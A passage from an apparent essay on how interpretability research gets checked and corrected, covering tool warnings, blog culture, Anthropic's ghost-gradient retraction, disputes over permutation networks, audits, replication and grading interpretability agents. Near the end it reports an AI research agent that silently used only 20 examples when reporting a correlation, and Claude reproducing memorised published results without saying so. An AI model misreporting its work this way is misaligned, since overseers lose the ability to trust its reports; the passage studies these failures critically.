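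Data scientists at the retail analytics company 84.51° later built their own example on the SHAP documentation's warning for a company blog, much as earlier writers had passed on the attention picture. They describe the warning as "tucked away" in the user documentation. The documentation's *Topical Overviews* page lists it second of three, straight after the introduction, so that description is a little unfair. But people who learn SHAP from a colleague's code may never open that page. The doubtful business papers that Ragodos and colleagues cite include several from 2023 and 2024, so the warning had not reached everybody by then.

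Vig's caveat became more explicit over time. The BertViz page now has a section headed "Attention as 'explanation'?", which states that attention weights do "not necessarily provide a direct explanation for predictions". Like Bastings and Filippova, it recommends saliency methods, and it directs users to other tools for them. One of those tools is Ecco, a library by Alammar, whose tutorial did much to spread the original picture. The section is near the bottom of the page, well below the sample code that most visitors want. Its advice is also incomplete, because some saliency methods fail the randomised-network test.

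University teaching took up the dispute fairly quickly. The TU Wien slides *Attention is interpretable explanation not explanation not not explanation maybe explanation* (Kovács, 2021) define faithfulness and then take students through Serrano and Smith, Jain and Wallace, and Wiegreffe and Pinter, all published two years earlier. Students taught this way learn the objections along with the method, whereas readers of the illustrated tutorial would have to find them on their own. For interventions, Heimersheim and Nanda's guide to activation patching covers both how to run the method and how to interpret the results.

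Written warnings only work if people read them, and Kaur and colleagues' participants misread the charts even though they had a tutorial. Changing what a tool displays may work better. Dillon and colleagues' bar chart includes a tree that joins features whose information about the outcome overlaps. The tree joins advertising with monthly usage and the date of the last upgrade, so an attentive user would see that the model could have used any of them. However, the user has to calculate the tree separately in the code and pass it to the chart as an option. The tree also covers only the features in the dataset, so it cannot show a cause that nobody measured, such as how much a customer needs the product.

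## How research blogs, critiques and retractions change the record

A warning in a library's documentation reaches only that library's users, but most claims about what happens inside networks spread through papers, forums and blogs. These outlets differ in who checks a claim before it is published and what happens to it afterwards. A blog post can be revised quickly, while a conference paper usually stays the same even if its authors have changed their minds.

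### Why so much of the work appears on blogs

The term "mechanistic interpretability" became known through the Circuits thread, a series of articles by OpenAI researchers that ran in the peer-reviewed online journal Distill from March 2020 to April 2021. Chris Olah coined the term for the series. Some of these researchers then moved to Anthropic and published on their own site, the Transformer Circuits Thread. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, report that until mid-2023 people in the mechanistic interpretability movement shared most of their work on blogs, on the forums LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, in Discord and Slack groups, or at invitation-only workshops. Many had come to language research from other fields because they feared that language models could threaten humanity's survival. Some argued against publishing, in case the findings helped others build dangerous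 systems.

Blogs suit small and unfinished results. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) include minor points that the team would probably never write a paper about, and ask readers to treat the results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. Outsiders can respond just as informally, as in one exchange that was probably too small for a conference. Anthropic had found that most latents in its widest sparse autoencoders (SAEs) hardly ever activated. Neel Nanda repeated the work and noticed that the encoder weights of these latents all pointed in nearly the same direction, whatever the random seed. Anthropic's February update suggested that the sparsity penalty had suppressed the latents before they found a useful direction, and tested some implications of this explanation on larger models.

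The Transformer Circuits Thread publishes comments on its papers, some from reviewers of early drafts and some from people who wrote in much later. The January update listed the recent comments because people who had already read a paper might never see them.

Informal critiques have drawbacks, which are greatest when a post accuses somebody of an error. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, point out that critiques on blogs and social media skip independent review, may disappear, and can turn into popularity contests. People who don't use the platform may never see the argument. An unfounded accusation can damage a good researcher's reputation. Researchers can also dismiss a sound objection to their paper because only the paper passed peer review. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they rely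 partly on anecdotes and personal experience, since there is little peer-reviewed evidence on post-publication critiques.

### Two communities and the charge of rediscovery

Language researchers had been studying the inside of networks since at least 2016, with a popular workshop, BlackboxNLP, from 2018 and a track at a main conference from 2020. Saphra and Wiegreffe come from this community, and Wiegreffe co-wrote *Attention is not not Explanation*. They describe how the mechanistic interpretability movement came to the same subject from image research. Olah chose the word "mechanistic" to distinguish his work on image classifiers from saliency maps, which Adebayo and colleagues and others had recently called into question. The movement therefore began partly as a response to one of the field's recurring errors. Its approach was new in image research, but when it turned to language models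 in 2021, it took up questions that language researchers had already worked on for years.

Researchers in the newer field of mechanistic interpretability and language researchers seldom read each other's work. Popular guides to mechanistic interpretability often began their reading lists in 2021 or 2022. A 2022 guide by Nanda credited activation patching to that year's ROME paper, although two teams had applied the technique to neural networks in 2020. Many language researchers didn't know about the newer group's forum posts, and that group may have mistaken their silence for a lack of interest.

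When the newer work began to appear at conferences, language researchers complained on social media that it reinvented existing tools. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, wrote that one paper failed to engage with about five years of relevant research. Saphra and Wiegreffe add that the newcomers repeated old methods and old debates, such as how far correlations can support causal conclusions and how flexible a map from activations to concepts should be. In their view, many earlier criticisms of probes also apply to SAEs.

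Missing citations are easy to see, but nobody seems to have measured whether researchers who skipped the older papers made more mistakes than those who read them. Some of the old lessons did carry over. In its early SAE work, for example, Anthropic compared its features with those from a random transformer. Saphra and Wiegreffe themselves observe that newer papers still present attention patterns as saliency maps, but more often back them up with interventions. They also credit the newer community with explaining how pairs of attention heads work together, and with much of the field's recent growth.

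According to the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), defenders of the mechanistic approach replied that detailed accounts of mechanisms gave a deeper understanding of models. The survey concludes that the clash led both communities to reconsider their methods. The defence is a reason to do the newer kind of work, but it doesn't answer the complaint that criticisms were ignored, because detailed accounts need controls as much as simple ones do.

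### Ghost gradients from January to April 2024

In January 2024, Anthropic proposed a remedy for dead latents, which are SAE latents that have stopped activating. ReLU gives a dead latent zero output and zero gradient, so ordinary training can't revive it. In very large SAEs, more than half of the latents could end up dead even with Anthropic's earlier remedy.

The new method, ghost gradients, adds a term to the training loss. At each step, the program computes what the SAE failed to reconstruct. It then runs only the dead latents, replacing ReLU with an exponential function so that each has a positive output and a gradient. The program scales their combined output to half the length of the missing part, and the extra term measures the distance between the two. Reducing this term pushes the dead latents towards what the SAE is missing. Anthropic reported that very few latents stayed dead,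 often none, although the method roughly doubled the computation needed.

In February, the team reported a bug in its code, which had marked every latent as dead for a number of steps at the start of training and applied the extra term to all of them. Experiments without the bug showed that the bug had improved the training loss. The team also narrowed its claim because ghost gradients, though a big improvement for one-layer models, had made little difference in early experiments on larger ones.

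Anthropic's March update reported that several earlier improvements no longer had a meaningful effect after other changes to training, including bug fixes. The January and February pages now carry notes that the team's views on ghost gradients have changed, with links to this update. Anthropic's April update described a training procedure without ghost gradients, because fewer than 1% of latents were now dead at the end of training.

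The January post had explained the method as a way to revive dead latents, but part of the benefit apparently came from the bug, which applied the extra term to latents that weren't dead. Anyone who wrote their own version from the January description would have left out the bug and might have got worse results than Anthropic did. If a library had adopted the method in January, someone would also have had to notice the later posts and update it.

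The team could correct itself quickly because its claim was about training loss, which it measured again after every change. There is no such measurement for checking a claim that latents are the model's own concepts. In the April update, the team acknowledges that the work on training "didn't grapple with loss not being the ultimate objective we care about".

### Two accounts of how networks combine permutations

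Peer-reviewed papers can disagree for longer, even about very small networks. A permutation is a rearrangement of a list of items, and applying two in a row gives another permutation. Five items have 120 permutations. Several teams trained a network with one hidden layer to take any two of these and output the result of combining them. There are only 14,400 possible inputs, so researchers can test every one, and mathematicians understand the task completely.

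Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the network multiplies matrices. Mathematicians can assign each permutation a matrix so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined permutation. Such an assignment is called a representation. In this account, the network looks up the matrices *ρ*(*a*) and *ρ*(*b*), multiplies them to get *ρ*(*ab*), and gives each candidate answer *c* the score

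tr(*ρ*(*ab*)*ρ*(*c*⁻¹)).

Here tr, the trace, is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal, and *c*⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes *c*. The score is highest when *c* is the right answer.

Adding hours on a clock works the same way, with rotations as the matrices. To compute 3 + 4, the network would rotate by seven hours and then, for each candidate answer, rotate back by that many hours. The candidate's score is the trace, which is twice the cosine of the remaining angle. The candidate 7 leaves an angle of zero and scores 2. The candidate 8 scores 1.73, and the candidate 1, on the opposite side of the clock from 7, scores −2.

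Chughtai and colleagues supported this account with several results. In their main network, scores from two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the outputs. They also reported finding the matrices in the input and output weights and the products in the hidden neurons. Removing the parts that should be essential under this account destroyed the network's performance, while removing the rest did not reduce it.

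*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reached a different conclusion about the same kind of network trained on the same task. It found that most neurons sort permutations into a few sets, called cosets, and respond almost identically to every permutation in a set. One coset, for example, contains all the permutations that move item 5 to place 2.

A neuron can use such sets to check where an item ends up. Suppose one permutation moves item 5 to place *i*, and the next moves whatever is in place *j* to place 1. Item 5 ends up in place 1 only if *i* = *j*. If the neuron receives 2*i* − 6 from one input and 6 − 2*j* from the other, the sum is 2(*i* − *j*), which is zero in exactly that case. ReLU also turns negative sums into zero, so a second neuron has to compute the same sum with the opposite sign. If either neuron fires, item 5 is not in place 1. Twenty-five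 such checks, one for each pairing of item and place, are enough to identify any permutation.

This account suggests that the network should do better if the absolute value replaces ReLU, because one neuron could then do the work of two. When Stander and colleagues made this change, the average loss fell from about two millionths to less than one trillionth, an improvement the matrix account does not predict. They argued that most of Chughtai and colleagues' evidence fitted the coset account equally well. For instance, the network's outputs would also match the predicted traces if it only counted the cosets that the answer and a candidate had in common. They found the matrix multiplication only in the trivial case where the network tracks whether a permutation is odd or even.

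#### What each account got right

Both papers appeared at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, and both claimed to have explained these networks completely. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that both teams had described the neurons correctly but missed how the neurons work together. (This is a different team from the Wu and colleagues who defended DAS.) In every network that Wu, Jaburi and colleagues examined, each neuron used a single representation, as Chughtai and colleagues had said, and was nearly constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues had said.

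Chughtai and colleagues left the ReLU step, where the multiplication was supposed to happen, as a black box. Stander and colleagues gave a condition for when a neuron's inputs should cancel, but many weights meet it, and some of those would make the network perform poorly. They also left out the constants the network adds to its outputs.

In the unified account, the matrices shuffle a small set of vectors. The most common representation has five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and the network needs at least 25 neurons, one for each ordered pair of vectors. Another four-dimensional representation needs at least ten vectors, and therefore at least 100 neurons. This difference also explained a puzzle in Chughtai and colleagues' data, where networks learned the first representation much more often than the second.

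Wu and colleagues tested the explanations by turning them into programs that guarantee a minimum accuracy for a network without trying every input. Such a program has to assume the worst case wherever the explanation leaves something open, so a vague explanation gives no guarantee. The program based on the unified account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks and took about a third as long as trying every input. The coset account gave no guarantee for any network, but Wu and colleagues don't regard this as a refutation because their program may have assumed worse cases than necessary.

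Their own account failed the test for about half of the networks, and they claim to understand only the other half. Many of the networks that failed did differ from the account. For example, some pairs of vectors had no neuron. They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that the coset account could not describe, and got results in the same direction. The success of those interventions was therefore only weak support for the coset account, although failure could have counted against it.

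The reconciliation, which concerned a network with one hidden layer, came 20 months after the first paper. The teams seem to have cooperated, since Stander and colleagues thank Chughtai for helpful discussions and Nanda for telling them not to hold back for fear of offending him.

### An audit with errors of its own

Lin and Liu want researchers to prevent such disputes by stating their assumptions, as economists do when they claim that a policy caused an outcome. Researchers making a causal claim would say so in the abstract, list their assumptions in a numbered section, test or stress-test at least one, and explain what would follow if the assumptions failed.

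None of the ten papers that Lin and Liu first audited had a section devoted to assumptions, although six discussed some. Five used a score such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without distinguishing the score from the claim, three distinguished them in part, and two kept them separate. Those two, which include Makelov and colleagues' paper on patching, were mainly critiques of existing methods.

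In a larger audit of 30 papers, two coders saw only each paper's title, abstract, venue, year and type of method. Lin and Liu emphasize that none of the 30 has a dedicated section on assumptions, but the coders could hardly have found one, because an abstract doesn't list a paper's sections. The team counted either 19 or 26 papers that put a score in place of an argument, depending on how it resolved the coders' disagreements. The coders agreed only weakly about whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, with a Cohen's *κ* of 0.26 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Lin and Liu state most of these limits and don't claim to have measured how common the problem is.

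They also found the substitution in all six abstracts on SAEs but in only two of seven on activation patching. They suggest that published critiques have made people who use patching more careful. That would be good evidence that critiques work, but so few abstracts, chosen by hand, can't show that it happened.

The audit contains factual errors too. It says that Trenton Bricken and colleagues attributed behaviour to features in GPT-2, but they studied a one-layer transformer. This mistake doesn't affect the argument, since the same assumptions apply to any model. A more serious error is the audit's criticism of Kevin Wang and colleagues for not engaging with an objection about parallel pathways. By the audit's own dates, Makelov and colleagues raised that objection a year after Wang's paper. Wang and colleagues could still have stated the assumption, which is Lin and Liu's main point.

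Lan and colleagues make a similar mistake when they use the dispute over permutations to argue for better auditing. They say the two accounts couldn't be compared because their methods were inconsistent, but Stander's and Wu's teams both say they used the same task and architecture as Chughtai's team. The accounts conflicted mainly because two descriptions fitted the same neurons, so a shared experimental protocol would not have prevented the dispute.

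People who know a paper only through its critics can pick up errors like these, much as many people concluded from the dead salmon study that brain scanning doesn't work.

### Why retractions are rare

None of the disputes described so far appears to have ended in a retraction, and formal errata also seem scarce. Retractions and errata are a poor measure of how many papers are wrong. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the largest machine-learning conferences have no editorial board that could remove a flawed paper after acceptance, and no procedure for attaching a correction. Nobody can force authors to withdraw a paper, and authors rarely withdraw one voluntarily, even after admitting a mistake.

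An erratum is appropriate for a bug or a mathematical error. Schaeffer and colleagues cite an OpenAI paper on learning from human feedback, which presented a formula as exact when it was only an upper bound. Later studies relied on the formula. Recalculating those studies' results could settle whether they change, but Schaeffer and colleagues knew of nobody who had done so.

A conceptual error usually leaves the data intact. For example, three prominent papers claimed that networks trained to keep track of their own position naturally develop units like those in the mammalian brain. Schaeffer and other researchers later argued that the units came from design choices built into the networks rather than from the task. The networks did contain such units, so correcting the reported numbers would not have addressed this criticism.

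Retracting a paper for this kind of error would often remove sound results too. Li and colleagues were wrong to infer that Othello-GPT's representation of the board must be nonlinear, but their finding that the model tracks the board was sound, and a retraction would have removed both. Authors can instead change the conclusion and keep the experiments, as Heap and colleagues did when they gave their paper on random transformers a new title about the flaws in the metrics. The old claim can still appear in citations, and Lan and colleagues' 2026 paper lists the work under its first title.

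Anthropic's April update includes an essay by Tom Henighan that defends the use of theories that may turn out to be wrong. Sadi Carnot relied on caloric theory, which treated heat as a massless substance that flows between objects, when he worked out a principle of heat engines that engineers still use. Henighan thinks the superposition hypothesis could likewise prove false and still lead to useful results. This is a good reason to keep working with an uncertain hypothesis, but Henighan's condition is that researchers design experiments that could prove it wrong.

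Even a published critique may reach few of the people who read the original. Distill published a reply to a well-known paper on adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a classifier), and the reply had about 2% as many citations as the paper. Schaeffer and colleagues want the main conferences to create a track for refutations and to involve the researchers whose papers are criticised in the review. This would give critics a publication that counts towards their careers, but it would help readers of the original paper only if the conference also linked the two, as Anthropic did with its notes on ghost gradients.

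### Replication and continuous review

Replication is much better at finding bugs than at finding conceptual errors. For example, the verb-choosing probe's result from the introduction could replicate every time, and its conclusion would be no better supported.

Lan and colleagues point to Second Look Research, a group that produces open-source replications of interpretability and other AI safety research. Its replicators have had to deal with incomplete code and with settings that differ from those in the papers. Rebuilding an experiment from scratch can uncover more than rerunning the original code, because the replicator has to make every choice again. Miller and colleagues' work on circuit scores, for example, showed how much a reported score depended on choices about ablation. Stander and colleagues set up the original experiment again and also tested a rival explanation. They found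 that much of the original evidence fitted both explanations.

Software can now do some of this checking. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes MechEvalAgent, a system that evaluates interpretability projects by running their code as well as reading their reports. In one project, an AI research agent reported how well a circuit's outputs correlated with the full model's. It had used only the first 20 examples without disclosing this, and MechEvalAgent found the discrepancy by running the test on the whole dataset. Research agents' reports were also often inconsistent or lacked justification. MechEvalAgent tended to give more detailed and specific reasons for its judgements than human experts did.

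Lan and colleagues want reviewing to continue after publication. They propose a website where people could annotate existing work with comments, failed replications, negative results and small extensions. Much of this material is already scattered across forum posts, chat servers and private messages. Users would also debate guidelines, such as when to run a method on a random network, and revise them as evidence came in. The site would record which assumptions and experiments each claim depends on, and if one of them failed, it would alert everyone who followed the claim.

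Tracing claims this way would help because a correction to one paper rarely reaches the papers that built on it. With such tracing, the March update would have flagged any later work that depended on the claim that ghost gradients help. But someone must first write down the assumptions, and Lin and Liu's audit suggests that authors seldom do this clearly. Lan and colleagues also suggest using probabilistic logic to estimate how likely each claim is to be true, with people checking the results, though these estimates could look more exact than the judgements behind them.

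Lan and colleagues respond to the worry that standards would stifle new methods by saying that the guidelines should be minimal and open to revision. They also warn against treating a completed checklist as proof of quality. A more serious problem is that careful checking takes time and earns little credit. They hope that public records of people's reviews and replications would help in job applications, but they acknowledge that the site depends on active users and that they haven't yet gathered any.

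### Grading automated researchers against published explanations

Errors in the record matter more when researchers use published findings to grade new methods. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 that designs its own experiments to determine what each component of a known circuit does. They ran it on six circuits from earlier papers and used a second model, GPT-5, to judge whether its explanations matched the published ones. The agent often scored fairly well, but when they looked more closely, they found several reasons to distrust the scores.

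Some of the published explanations were doubtful. An earlier paper had labelled one attention head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", one that attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently support this, so Haklay and colleagues checked 150 examples of ordinary text. The previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them. The original label came from a narrower set of prompts and may fit those better. Even so, an agent would lose marks for reporting the inconsistency.

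Suppose a paper describes ten attention heads and gets two of them wrong. If the paper is used as the answer key, an agent that analyses all ten correctly scores 80%, while one that remembers the paper scores 100%.

Claude remembered at least one of the papers. When Haklay and colleagues asked it about the circuit for indirect object identification, it listed heads by layer and number and described their published roles without running any experiments. It never mentioned recognising the task during the analysis, and its answers were not perfect, so memorisation would have been easy to miss. For another circuit, it could guess an algorithm similar to the published one.

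Haklay and colleagues mixed increasing amounts of scrambled data into the agent's experimental results to find out how much it relied on them. Performance dropped sharply once more than about 70% of the mixture was scrambled, so memory alone can't explain the scores. Below that level, performance barely changed, either because the agent could still see the pattern in the data or because it already knew the answer.

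Comparing final answers also doesn't measure how the agent reached them. The agent averaged 14.2 tool calls per component and tested its hypotheses on new prompts, yet it scored about the same as a system that read a fixed set of results once. An agent gets no credit for trying to refute its explanation if the explanation stays the same.

Haklay and colleagues propose a measure for scoring groupings of attention heads without relying on published explanations. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output, so a good analysis should group together heads that can replace each other. On four of five circuits, groupings that scored better tended to agree more with the published ones, although that comparison still uses the published work as its standard. The measure can show that heads behave alike, but a correct group would get the same score even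 if it were misnamed.
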